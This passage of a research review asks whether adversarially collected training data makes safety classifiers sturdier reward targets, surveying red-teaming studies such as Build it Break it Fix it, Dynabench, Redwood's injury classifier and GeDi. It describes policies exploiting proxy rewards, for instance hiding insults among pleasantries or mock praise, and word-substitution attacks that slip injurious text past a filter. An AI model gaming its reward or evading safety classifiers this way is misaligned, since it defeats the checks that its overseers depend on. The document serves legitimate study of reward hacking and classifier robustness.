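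γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the gold curve).

If the area under the gold curve is 2, and the proxy curve lies above it everywhere with an area of 3, then γ is 0.5. A perfect proxy has a γ of zero. Measuring γ for a single reward model takes over 500,000 model runs, so a test that predicts γ with less computation would be valuable.

They compared 16 designs for such a test. One of them, which the original RewardBench uses for mathematics, pairs solutions written by people with wrong answers from a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Scores on this test explained at most 3% of the variation in γ, partly because of length. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often tell them apart without checking the mathematics. In the best design, a reward model had to score three correct answers above three wrong ones,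 all drawn from a variety of language models. Scores on this test explained 94% of the variation with one policy and 84% with another.

The tests that best predicted γ did not best predict how well PPO would work. One design with an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ reached only 0.74 for PPO, while another reached more than 0.83. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against tuning a benchmark to match γ as closely as possible. Their results were also weaker for safety, the subject closest to the classifiers discussed here. They used nine reward models and had a language model judge whether the policy had refused or complied. The rank correlation was above 0.6, but r² was not significant, which they attribute to the judge's instability.

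Their findings suggest that a good test of a safety classifier would include several safe and several unsafe replies to each prompt, drawn from many models and similar in length and style. A collection of human attacks would be too narrow.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives similar scores to all the outputs a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The paper measures this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's outputs for one prompt. If a classifier scores two equally likely replies at 0.51 and 0.49, the variance is 0.0001, whereas scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same ranking but a variance of 0.16.

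To test this, they trained five reward models that differed only in where their response pairs came from. One used only pairs written by the starting policy, one used only pairs from a public dataset, and three used mixtures. The model trained only on public data was the most accurate on public data, at 76%, but the least accurate on the policy's own outputs, at 59%. The researchers also included a perfectly accurate model whose scores they had compressed into a narrow range. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the model with compressed scores, which was accurate but improved the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

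These results are about the speed of optimization, and a classifier that is slow to optimize against is easy to mistake for a safe one. Adversarial rounds could produce such a classifier by making it less confident about ordinary text. Longer runs can give different results. Razin and colleagues found that with enough training on a proxy, the gold reward levels off early and may fall.

### Attackers and second judges

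Researchers test a classifier's robustness as well as its accuracy before optimizing against it. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, report that robustness in a reward model carries over to the policy. In their reinforcement learning runs, answers became 40% shorter while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers, rose by 7%. But a robustness test that uses a weak attack can overstate how robust a model is.

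The attack success rate is the share of attempts to fool the classifier that succeed. If the test attacks come from the annotators who wrote the training data, an adversarially trained classifier will do well partly because it has learned their style. The rate also doesn't count false positives, so a classifier that marks everything as unsafe gets a perfect result. A rate that is low enough against human attackers may still be too high against an optimizer, which makes far more attempts.

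Researchers can also measure how long an attacker needs to fool the classifier, as Ziegler and colleagues did for their injury classifier. Time is still informative when nearly every attacker eventually succeeds. But it depends on the attackers and their tools, and the average is hard to interpret if some attackers give up, because nobody knows how much longer they would have needed.

A developer can also score the optimized policy's outputs with a second model that played no part in training. If the proxy reward rises while the second model's scores fall, the policy is probably exploiting the proxy. Agreement is less informative, because both models may make the same mistakes, especially if they share a base model or learned from similar data. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human judgement.

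Errors shared by the proxy and the judge can make a comparison between classifiers badly misleading. Suppose that 40% of the forum policy's replies contain mock praise, which only the proxy misclassifies as polite, and another 30% hide an insult among repeated pleasantries, which both the proxy and the judge miss. The judge flags 40% of replies as insulting, when 70% are. Adversarial rounds then train the proxy to detect mock praise, and the new policy hides insults among pleasantries in 70% of its replies. The judge now flags no insults, although the policy is as insulting as before.

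A high average agreement with human readers doesn't rule this out. In an example from Viola, two evaluators both have a correlation of about 0.95 with the real results of three candidates on three tasks, but one picks the best candidate on two of the tasks and the other picks it on none. A pooled correlation can be high just because an evaluator gives hard tasks lower scores. A judge might likewise agree with people about which prompts lead to unsafe replies but be unable to tell which of two replies to the same prompt is unsafe. People therefore need to read some of the outputs, particularly those with the highest proxy reward.

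### An experiment that would settle the matter

To find out whether adversarial data collection makes a classifier a safer target, researchers would have to vary only the collection method. The five reward models of Razin and colleagues are a useful template, since they share a base model and a training method. Wallace and colleagues compared the relevant ways of collecting data, but they measured accuracy and did not optimize a policy against the resulting models.

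One group of annotators would write safe and unsafe texts without seeing a model. A second group would write against a fixed classifier, and a third against a classifier that the researchers retrain after every round. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether retraining between rounds matters. All the annotators would get the same instructions, and their texts would go through the same label checks. Each group would supply the same number of texts, say 20,000, with the same share of unsafe ones. A large gold model could assign the labels, so that its score can later count as the truth.

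The researchers would then set aside the classifiers that the annotators attacked and train new ones from a single base model, with several random seeds for each dataset. Otherwise the classifier from the repeated rounds might benefit from its additional training.

Adversarial labels take more work to collect than the same number of static ones, because a text that fools a classifier takes longer to write. The researchers could therefore train further classifiers on two, four and eight times as much static data to find out how many static labels it takes to match the adversarial ones.

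Next, they would freeze the classifiers and put their scores on a common scale, since a KL penalty restrains a policy less when the scores are more spread out. They would then optimize the same starting policy against each classifier, with the same prompts. The best-of-n runs would use the same values of n, and the reinforcement learning runs would use the same number of steps and range of penalties. Every run would include the same reward for helpfulness, because otherwise the policy could satisfy any of the classifiers with polite but empty replies.

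The main result would be how the gold reward changes as optimization increases, including how high and how late it peaks and how far it then falls. Plotting the gold reward against the proxy reward and the number of steps, as well as the KL divergence, would show whether a classifier only slows the policy down. Human readers who don't know which classifier a policy was trained on would check a random sample of outputs and the highest-scoring ones.

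If gold reward peaks higher and later with the classifier from the repeated rounds, under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, that would mean adversarial collection works as hoped. If the classifier resists human attackers better but gold reward follows the same curve as with static data, that would suggest people and policies find different errors. If the classifier helps with best-of-n sampling but not with reinforcement learning, the rounds probably made exploits rarer but left the highest-scoring ones in place.

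## Do adversarial rounds produce classifiers that are more accurate and harder to fool?

Adversarial rounds make a classifier harder to fool, at least for people who attack it in the way its annotators did. Their effect on accuracy is less consistent. In a randomized experiment, one adversarial round made models worse on most tests drawn from other sources, but in a longer experiment, twenty rounds on a narrow set of texts made a model clearly better on new examples about the same texts. None of these studies optimized a policy against the resulting classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about optimization.

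### Messages written to get past a classifier

The comparison closest to the forum example comes from *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained BERT, Google's pretrained language model, as a classifier on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a tenth of them offensive. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that the classifier marked as safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. In each of three rounds, the researchers collected 1,000 such messages and then retrained the classifier. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one.

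For comparison, the researchers asked crowdworkers for 3,000 offensive messages without giving them a classifier to fool. They mixed each collection with harmless chat, nine harmless messages for every offensive one.

The study reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) and recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

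F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. For example, a classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Test messages | Original classifier | With static messages added | With adversarial messages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Static messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages, all rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
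| Adversarial messages, round three | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The original classifier scored zero on the adversarial messages because they had all already fooled it. Training on adversarial data instead of static data raised F1 by 26 points on attacks and lowered it by about 4 points on each of the other two tests.

About 18% of the static messages contained profanity, compared with less than 3% in each adversarial round. In a sample of 100 messages of each type, raters found negation in 23 adversarial messages and 12 static ones. The adversarial messages also had more figurative language and more insults that depend on world knowledge. But the test and training attacks came from the same collection effort, so the classifier may also have learned some of the workers' habits.

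The workers' success rates measure how well the classifier resisted people who could adapt to it. In the third round, 83% of their messages got past the original classifier, but only 19% got past the one retrained twice. Nobody attacked the classifier trained on static messages, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from adversarial writing and how much from having 2,000 more offensive examples. The score of 13.7 in the last row of the table suggests that static examples would have helped much less. That score is probably somewhat too low, though, because the researchers chose test messages that had fooled a classifier trained on much of the same data as the static one.

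A 19% success rate is also high for an optimization target, because even ten independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

The improvement carried over poorly to a new kind of attack. When Dinan and colleagues let workers write the next line of a conversation instead of a single message, the average worker's score against a classifier that had been through all three rounds rose from 1.6 to 2.89 out of 5. In one conversation, a speaker who had just been asked about cooking said they preferred reading, and the worker replied "reading the menu doesnt count", which is an insult only in context.

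Dinan and colleagues asked workers only for offensive messages that the classifier missed, not for harmless ones that it flagged. On the Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 82% to 86% after three rounds, while precision fell from 85% to 71%. The classifier caught more offensive comments partly because it flagged more comments of every kind. This matters if the classifier is used as a reward, because a policy gains more from an exploit when good answers score too low.

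### Attacks in both directions

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had twenty trained annotators look for both kinds of error. The annotators produced 41,255 entries over four rounds, 54% of them hateful. From the second round on, half of the entries were perturbations, about 15,000 in total. These were existing entries that an annotator had changed just enough to reverse the label, for example by changing the target from an ethnic group to the local council. A classifier that relies on a few hostile words will get either the original or the changed version wrong.

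The researchers trained the first classifier, a RoBERTa model, on 468,928 entries from eleven existing datasets. The share of annotators' entries that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3% in the second, 27.8% in the third and 27.7% in the fourth. The later rates are hard to compare with the first because annotators wrote the perturbations without seeing how the classifier scored them. Annotators also became more skilled, so the classifier may have improved more than the rates indicate.

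Progress may also have stalled after the third round. Shirali and colleagues show that this can happen, particularly when annotators disagree about labels, and disagreement grew in this project. Agreement about the original entries fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Vidgen and colleagues also tested their classifiers on HateCheck, a separate collection of 3,728 short texts that covers 18 forms of hate and 11 kinds of harmless text that resemble it. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. The second classifier, trained before any perturbations existed, did worse than the first on the harmless texts, at 67%, but the last one reached 93%. HateCheck was a favourable test, however, because the researchers had given second-round annotators a list of known weaknesses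 that overlaps with those HateCheck tests, and 21 entries match HateCheck texts apart from capitals and punctuation.

The study did not include an equally large set of new static data to compare against. The closest substitute is the first classifier's training set, which had almost half a million static entries. The last classifier was trained on those entries plus fewer than 25,000 new ones. Such a large gain from so few examples is impressive, but the new entries also came from better-trained annotators, had more evenly balanced labels and, in many cases, were paired with a perturbed version.

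Results for single rounds suggest that these other features mattered a great deal. The researchers measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries. A classifier trained only on the first round, which had neither perturbations nor the list of weaknesses, scored 52 on the fourth round's test entries. One trained only on the second round, which had both, scored 75. The last classifier, trained with all the earlier data, scored 76. Half of those test entries were perturbations, which favours classifiers trained on some, but the results still suggest that changing what annotators did had more effect than adding rounds.

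The project also shows how easily a classifier can learn its annotators' style. Some annotators reused one sentence with different groups filled in, until the researchers banned such templates. In the second round, accuracy was high when the same people had written the training and test entries, but it dropped substantially when the researchers reserved some annotators for the test set. They therefore took about half of every test set from people whose writing was not in the training data.

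### Attacking a chatbot instead of a classifier

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) built the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset by having crowdworkers try to goad chatbots into unsafe replies. Each worker talked with a bot for 14 turns and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels. Open questions about sensitive topics drew out unsafe replies best, and the researchers rewrote the instructions to recommend these over swearing at the bot.

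The dataset contains 5,784 conversations and about 79,000 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and bots wrote a third of those. The classifier's data therefore includes roughly 10,000 offensive messages from language models, whose output the classifier would judge if it were used as a reward. These messages aren't on-policy data, but they may resemble a policy's mistakes more closely than human-written insults do.

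Xu and colleagues added the conversations to the training data of a classifier already trained on Dinan and colleagues' messages. F1 rose from 60.7 to 80.8 on new adversarial conversations and fell by 1.5 to 2 points on three older tests. Most of the gain remained when the classifier was given only the latest message, with an F1 of 78.3. Xu and colleagues had no static dataset of the same size for comparison, so the gain could come from training on chatbot conversations in general rather than from the workers' attempts to provoke the bots. Developers have since used classifiers trained on this dataset and on Vidgen and colleagues' dataset as rewards.

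### One round with random assignment

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, assigned annotators at random to isolate the effect of the adversarial task. The models in this study read a short passage and a question and mark the words in the passage that answer the question, rather than labeling text as safe or unsafe. The study is still valuable here because it controls for differences between annotators and between source texts.

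A total of 741 people wrote questions about 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. Some tried to fool BERT, others tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the rest had no model to fool. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong.

The researchers then made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the BERT and no-model groups. The first contained only adversarial questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the adversarial questions, including failed attempts, and the third was a random sample of the static questions. For any given passage, all three sets had the same number of questions. The table shows the percentage of questions for which RoBERTa marked exactly the right words after training on each set.

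| Test | Static questions | All adversarial questions | Only questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions aimed at RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial questions aimed at BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| SearchQA | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |

The adversarial questions in the first two rows come from an earlier study, so the gains there don't depend on using the same annotators for training and test questions. Adversarial training also helped on DROP, which is itself an adversarial dataset. Training on static questions worked better on the remaining four. When the researchers trained BERT instead of RoBERTa, training on static questions gave significantly better results than training on successful adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets,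 and by more than 10 points on six of them.

A likely reason is that annotators stopped asking the kinds of questions the model already handled well. In equally large samples, 148 of the static questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. A model trained on the successful attacks therefore saw few questions about dates. A safety classifier could develop the same gap. If annotators find that it catches every direct threat, they will stop writing direct threats, and a classifier trained only on their attacks will rarely see one.

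Keeping the failed attacks reduces the damage. It improved results on all four of the ordinary tests in the table, and Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may affect the data more than succeeding does. Combining adversarial data with static data also helps. After the researchers added 23,100 existing questions to each training set, RoBERTa's deficit on TriviaQA from training on all the adversarial questions shrank from 3.7 points to 1.3. Adversarial data then did slightly better than static data on a set of biomedical questions, but it still trailed by more than 5 points on SearchQA.

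### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues suspected that adversarial data would help more if it were collected over many more rounds. To make that feasible, they used only ten passages, from old books on topics like yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Three groups of annotators wrote sentences that did or did not follow from a passage. One group had no model to fool, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds. About 7,000 of each group's 11,000 sentences passed the label checks.

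Eight researchers wrote the test's 1,000 sentences without using a model. They tried to write difficult sentences that covered many kinds of reasoning, but did not try to fool any particular system. After removing 21 sentences with unclear labels, Wallace and colleagues measured human accuracy at 93.2%.

Static data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds. Accuracy with static data then levelled off, while accuracy with adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's sentences was right 84.4% of the time and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on static data, which implies that the static-data model was right about 79% of the time. The model trained on data written against the fixed model scored between these two, and the differences between all three were statistically significant.

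The sentences help explain the order. Annotators fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate, and their sentences were slightly more alike than the static ones. Their success rate against the updated model fell, and their sentences became more varied and grammatically more complex, as the forum example suggests.

Adversarial sentences also contained fewer shortcuts. A model that saw only the sentence, and not the passage, could guess the label correctly 75% of the time with static data and about 70% with either kind of adversarial data. This is probably the most important finding for optimization, because a classifier that relies on shortcuts is open to causal Goodhart effects. Many shortcuts remained, since always guessing the more common label would be correct only roughly 55% of the time.

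An adversarial example cost about twice as much as a static one because it took longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial data better value in the long run, because collecting more static data had nearly stopped helping. These results suggest that a developer who can afford only a few rounds would do better with static data.

### Why the two experiments differ

The number of rounds explains part of the difference. Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, and Wallace and colleagues also found that static data did better after one round. The amount of training data can't fully explain the difference, because Kaushik and colleagues got more examples from their one round than Wallace and colleagues got from all 20 of theirs.

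However, Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions for each of 3,412 passages, while Wallace and colleagues had about 700 sentences for each of ten passages. Annotators who write 700 sentences about a passage can cover many of the ways a model might misread it, but with only three questions they may add just a few odd cases, which a model can memorize without learning anything general.

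The choice of test matters at least as much. Wallace and colleagues found their gain on new sentences about the same ten passages. On two datasets with other texts, the models from all three groups did about equally well, and no better than the model they had started from. Kaushik and colleagues tested mostly on other kinds of text and found losses. Wallace and colleagues may have avoided such losses because their model had already learned from three large static datasets, much as adding existing questions reduced the losses in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment.

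Like Wallace and colleagues, a developer who plans to use a classifier as a reward can choose the prompts and have annotators write thousands of replies to the same kinds of prompts that the policy will receive. But the policy's replies drift away from what the annotators wrote, and neither experiment found a dependable benefit on text from a different source. Many rounds could plausibly correct a local error, such as misjudging mock praise of a kind that annotators narrowly missed, but misjudging twelve repetitions of "have a wonderful day" would not be a local error.

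### Do the attacks only expose one model's quirks?

Critics often object that adversarial examples depend too much on the model that annotators were trying to fool. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that adversarially built test sets guarantee that current models score poorly while obscuring the abilities a test should measure.

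In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models on ordinary data and tested them on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset that annotators wrote over three rounds, with RoBERTa as the target in the last two. On those two rounds, most models did no better than chance, and RoBERTa scored markedly below it. This suggests that the attacks exploited general weaknesses as well as some particular to the target.

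Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) give the fullest reply in *Dynabench*, which describes a web platform for adversarial collection that Kaushik and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues both used. Annotators on the platform can check which words influenced the model's prediction and explain why they think an example fooled it. The paper accepts that the data may depend too heavily on the target model. It recommends having annotators attack several models with different architectures at once, testing on every earlier round as well as the latest, and mixing in data that people wrote without a target model. It concedes that these steps guarantee nothing about future models.

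Wallace and colleagues tested the objection by training a newer model, ALBERT, on data that annotators had written with RoBERTa as the target. ALBERT's accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with static data, 84.6% with data written against the fixed RoBERTa model and 85.8% with data written against the updated one. The order was the same as for RoBERTa, so the adversarial data did more than correct RoBERTa's quirks. But data written against the updated model led to only 16% fewer errors than static data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa. This could mean that some of the benefit was specific to RoBERTa, or that a better model has less to gain from adversarial data. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no one wrote attacks against ALBERT.

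Transfer also failed in one case where it should have been easy. Kaushik and colleagues found that ELECTRA did no better on the earlier study's adversarial tests after training on questions written to fool it than after training on static questions. Annotators had written those tests to fool other models.

The objection has less force for a reward than for a benchmark. A benchmark that singles out one classifier's peculiar errors is unfair to that classifier, but finding those errors is useful to a developer who intends to optimize a policy against it, because they are among the errors the policy will exploit. The developer needs to know whether retraining removes those errors or replaces them with others. An old set of attacks can't show that, so someone has to attack the retrained classifier, as Dinan and colleagues and Vidgen and colleagues did in each new round. Switching to a different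 base model after the last round would give up part of this benefit.

### Would current models give the same result?

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats these comparisons with current models. The evidence comes from models such as BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and ALBERT, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Larger language models already handle much of the negation, figurative language and background knowledge that fooled Dinan and colleagues' first classifier, so adversarial rounds would start from fewer and different errors.

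Finding those errors would take more work. Kiela and colleagues report that by the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, fewer than one in ten crowdworker attempts produced a verified error. They put the cost of each example in that dataset at about a dollar, compared with 50 to 64 cents in two large static datasets, and expected it to rise as models improved. They also predicted that linguists experienced in probing models would take over the work from crowdworkers.

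The errors that remain may also be less useful. Phang and colleagues used 18 models of varying strength to remove the easy examples from existing test sets. The stronger the model, the more the original annotators had disagreed about the examples that were left. If the same happens when people write attacks, label noise will account for a larger share of a strong classifier's apparent errors.

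## Does a hardened classifier hold up when it filters or steers decoding?

When a classifier only filters outputs, rounds of adversarial data collection make it harder for people to get unsafe text past it. But the most careful experiment found no measurable effect on the ordinary outputs of a generator not optimized against the classifier. There is less evidence about steering because the best-known steering classifiers were trained on static data. The clearest sign that adversarial training can change what an optimizer produces comes from image classifiers, which were trained on computed attacks rather than attacks written by people.

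### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler and colleagues built their injury classifier in 2022 as a filter for a system meant to continue a story by one sentence without injuring any characters. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on fan fiction, generated a fourth sentence from the previous three. The 304-million-parameter classifier accepted or rejected it, and the generator had up to 100 attempts. A sentence counted as injurious if it introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or cut, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death also counted.

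The researchers trained a baseline classifier on ordinary snippets and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote injurious snippets on a web page that showed the classifier's score, and they could submit a snippet once its score fell below 0.05. This produced 1,492 training examples. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, and the researchers kept the 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted, though people judged only 21% of these to be injurious. In the third, contractors rewrote injurious snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

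After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed one ordinary snippet for every attack they added, so all four classifiers learned from the same number of examples, 166,210. But the design can't separate the effect of more rounds from the effect of a new kind of attack.

The researchers chose the thresholds by having contractors compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. They wanted the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that contractors would prefer the filtered sentence in at least 48% of comparisons, where 50% means no loss of quality. All four thresholds were close to 0.002. At that level, the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets and 50–60% of the generator's proposed sentences.

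The researchers then tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets from the unmodified generator, 2,447 of them injurious.

| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated injuries per 100,000 filtered outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 2 | 3.0 |
| Manual attacks added | 3 | 4.9 |
| Paraphrases added | 2 | 3.4 |
| Tool-assisted rewrites added | 2 | 2.2 |

The last column corrects for prompts whose continuations the classifier usually rejects, which would otherwise count too little. The differences are well within the margin of error, which runs from 0 to 7.0 for the first classifier and from 0 to 5.6 for the last. With so few misses, the test probably couldn't have detected even a halving of the error rate. But the classifiers also performed about equally well at higher thresholds, where they missed more injuries, so a large benefit is unlikely.

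The last classifier took contractors about twice as long to fool as the baseline. With the rewriting tool, the average time rose from 13 minutes to 26. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the 44 is uncertain and could be anywhere from 31 to 67. The last classifier also caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions, and the attacks that did fool it worked nearly as well on those versions. Retraining therefore seems to have removed weaknesses without adding many new ones, which is better than the stalled progress that Shirali and colleagues' theory allows for.

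A developer who tested these classifiers only on samples from the unmodified generator would have concluded that the adversarial rounds were useless. The experiment doesn't test optimization, though, since a filter applies very little selection pressure. If it accepts 45% of the proposals for a prompt, the KL divergence from the generator is log(1/0.45), or about 0.8, roughly the same as for best-of-5 sampling. Doubling the attack time is also a small obstacle for an optimizer, because if a policy's search slowed by the same factor, twice as many samples would make up for it.

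### What the researchers took back

In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler reassessed the project for the team in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). The team had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and it had fallen well short. Ziegler wrote that the tone of the first announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of its progress. The team didn't retract any measurements. Because poor choices in the training process could explain the weak results, Ziegler didn't consider the project a demonstrated negative result.

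The first of the post's two follow-up findings is that the classifier had barely learned from its own adversarial examples. It scored more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites below 0.5, although most of them were injurious. A filter can compensate with a threshold of 0.002, but a reward depends on the whole range of scores. Suppose the classifier rates an injurious sentence as 1% likely to be injurious and a harmless one as 0.1% likely. The filter rejects the first and accepts the second. If the reward is one minus that probability, the two sentences get rewards of 0.99 and 0.999. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy would then favour the harmless sentence over the injurious one by only 9% more than the starting model did. The same classifier could therefore be a good filter and a nearly useless reward, unless the developer used the logit or gave every sentence above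 the threshold the same low reward.

The second finding is a much more serious failure than those the contractors had found. In about 40 minutes with the rewriting tools, a team member produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier rated it as 0.1% likely to be injurious, so the filter would have accepted it. The man's last words are a string of unrelated phrases about patrol vehicles and nighttime spying, which nobody would write for a story. Like the repeated pleasantries in the forum example, they came from optimizing the score, in this case by repeatedly replacing words with whatever lowered it most. A policy could do the same kind of search automatically and much faster.

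Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. Contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and many reused simple tactics. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. Ziegler recommended collecting data in many small batches, retraining after each, and giving contractors incentives to write about severe injuries. The project is therefore weaker evidence against frequent retraining than its three rounds might suggest.

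A commenter on the post reported that GPT-3 also missed the exploding eyes when asked directly, but noticed them when told to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas, one of the researchers, replied that he wasn't surprised that a different model caught an attack on Redwood's classifier, and that the relevant question was how easily someone could find a failure in the new model with the same tools.

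Larger classifiers may benefit more from adversarial training. FAR AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) reports that adversarially trained models become clearly more robust as they get larger, but models trained only on clean data improve little. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to avoid many of their classifier's failures, but thought the overall situation would stay the same because even the best models of 2022 failed to understand many things that people understand. That reason is weaker now because language models have improved so much.

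### Filters for chatbots

In the chatbot study described earlier, Xu and colleagues used classifiers as filters, and the bot changed the subject whenever the classifier flagged its reply. People judged the bot's replies in 180 adversarial conversations. Without a filter, 55.0% of the replies were safe. Dinan and colleagues' classifier raised this to 78.2%, and a newer classifier trained on the same data raised it to 87.2%. Adding conversations in which people had provoked chatbots to the training data raised it to 94.4%. This last step also reduced the share of replies that most people would consider unsafe from 3.3% to 0.6%, so the remaining failures were milder.

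In ordinary conversation, the last filter changed the subject 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the one before it, so the gain didn't come from flagging more messages of every kind. People also found the bot about as engaging as without a filter. But the test conversations came from the same collection effort as the new training data. Every classifier's training data also included some adversarial messages, so the study has no purely static filter for comparison.

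Public use was a harder test. Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 with a filter trained on both Dinan and colleagues' attacks and the provoked chatbot conversations. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label thousands of messages from the chatbot's conversations with the public. The filter's F1 on these messages was 51.4, and retraining on this kind of data raised it to 98.4. The first figure makes the filter look worse than it was, because the filter had been running during those conversations and any unsafe reply in the data had already got past it. Crowdworkers judged only 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, and 2.4% in conversations with many flagged messages.

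Optimization has a similar selection effect, so a hardened classifier could do well on old attacks and still misclassify most of the unsafe outputs that remain. Retraining on the new data left F1 almost unchanged on three older tests, but lowered it from 86.2 to 78.7 on Dinan and colleagues' adversarial messages. Unlike the injury classifier, this filter seems to have lost some of its resistance to earlier attacks.

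### Steering one token at a time

To steer decoding, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, use a small language model as the classifier. It can predict the next token in two modes, one for toxic text and one for harmless text. If the two kinds of text are equally common, Bayes' rule turns its predictions into a probability that a text is harmless:

P(harmless | text) = P(text | harmless) / [P(text | harmless) + P(text | toxic)].

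Running the small model once in each mode is enough to score every possible next token. An ordinary classifier would have to read each of the 20,000 or more candidates separately. The method then adjusts the generator's probability P₀ for each token as FUDGE does, but with an exponent ω that sets how strongly the classifier steers:

P(next token) ∝ P₀(next token) × P(harmless | text so far + next token)^ω.

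The full method also adjusts for the length of the text and removes some low-scoring tokens.

Suppose a forum reply begins "People like you are", this beginning is equally likely under both modes, and the generator is limited to three continuations.

| Next token | Generator | Toxic mode | Harmless mode | P(harmless) | Steered, ω = 1 | Steered, ω = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 50% | 38% | 2% | 0.05 | 6% | 0% |
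| helpful | 30% | 4% | 16% | 0.80 | 54% | 32% |
| precious | 20% | 1% | 9% | 0.90 | 40% | 68% |

On this forum "precious" nearly always introduces mock praise, but the small model rates it too highly because it was trained on friendlier comments. Gentle steering nearly eliminates "idiots" and makes "helpful" the most likely word, but strong steering makes "precious" the most likely. Krause and colleagues had the generator always choose the most likely token. In this example, such a system would switch from "helpful" to "precious" in every reply once ω passed about 3.4. If adversarial rounds trained the small model to rate "precious" at 0.3, stronger steering would make the word less likely.

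For GeDi, Krause and colleagues trained a small model on a static collection of labelled online comments and used it to steer the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. People rated 100 outputs from each system on a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). The average fell from 1.45 to 1.17 or 1.13, depending on how they trained the small model, and linguistic quality did not suffer. *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a later human evaluation in which GeDi reduced toxicity very well but made the text less fluent and coherent. That evaluation compared GeDi with the paper's own method on only 50 prompts, so it is weak evidence that GeDi generally makes text less fluent and coherent.

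Yang and Klein tested their steering method, FUDGE, on poetry. FUDGE keeps the steering strength at 1, because a higher value would no longer follow Bayes' rule. The generator read the first line of a rhyming couplet and wrote the second, and a simple program checked the second line's metre, its rhyme and whether it ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained one classifier for each requirement on a fixed set of 10 million texts written by GPT-2. Over 154 couplets, steering raised the success rate from 0% to 44%, while an automatic measure of grammaticality fell from 0.52 to 0.44. Classifiers trained on static data can therefore make steering very useful, although more than half the couplets still failed. The success rate is also an imperfect measure, since the program passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines.

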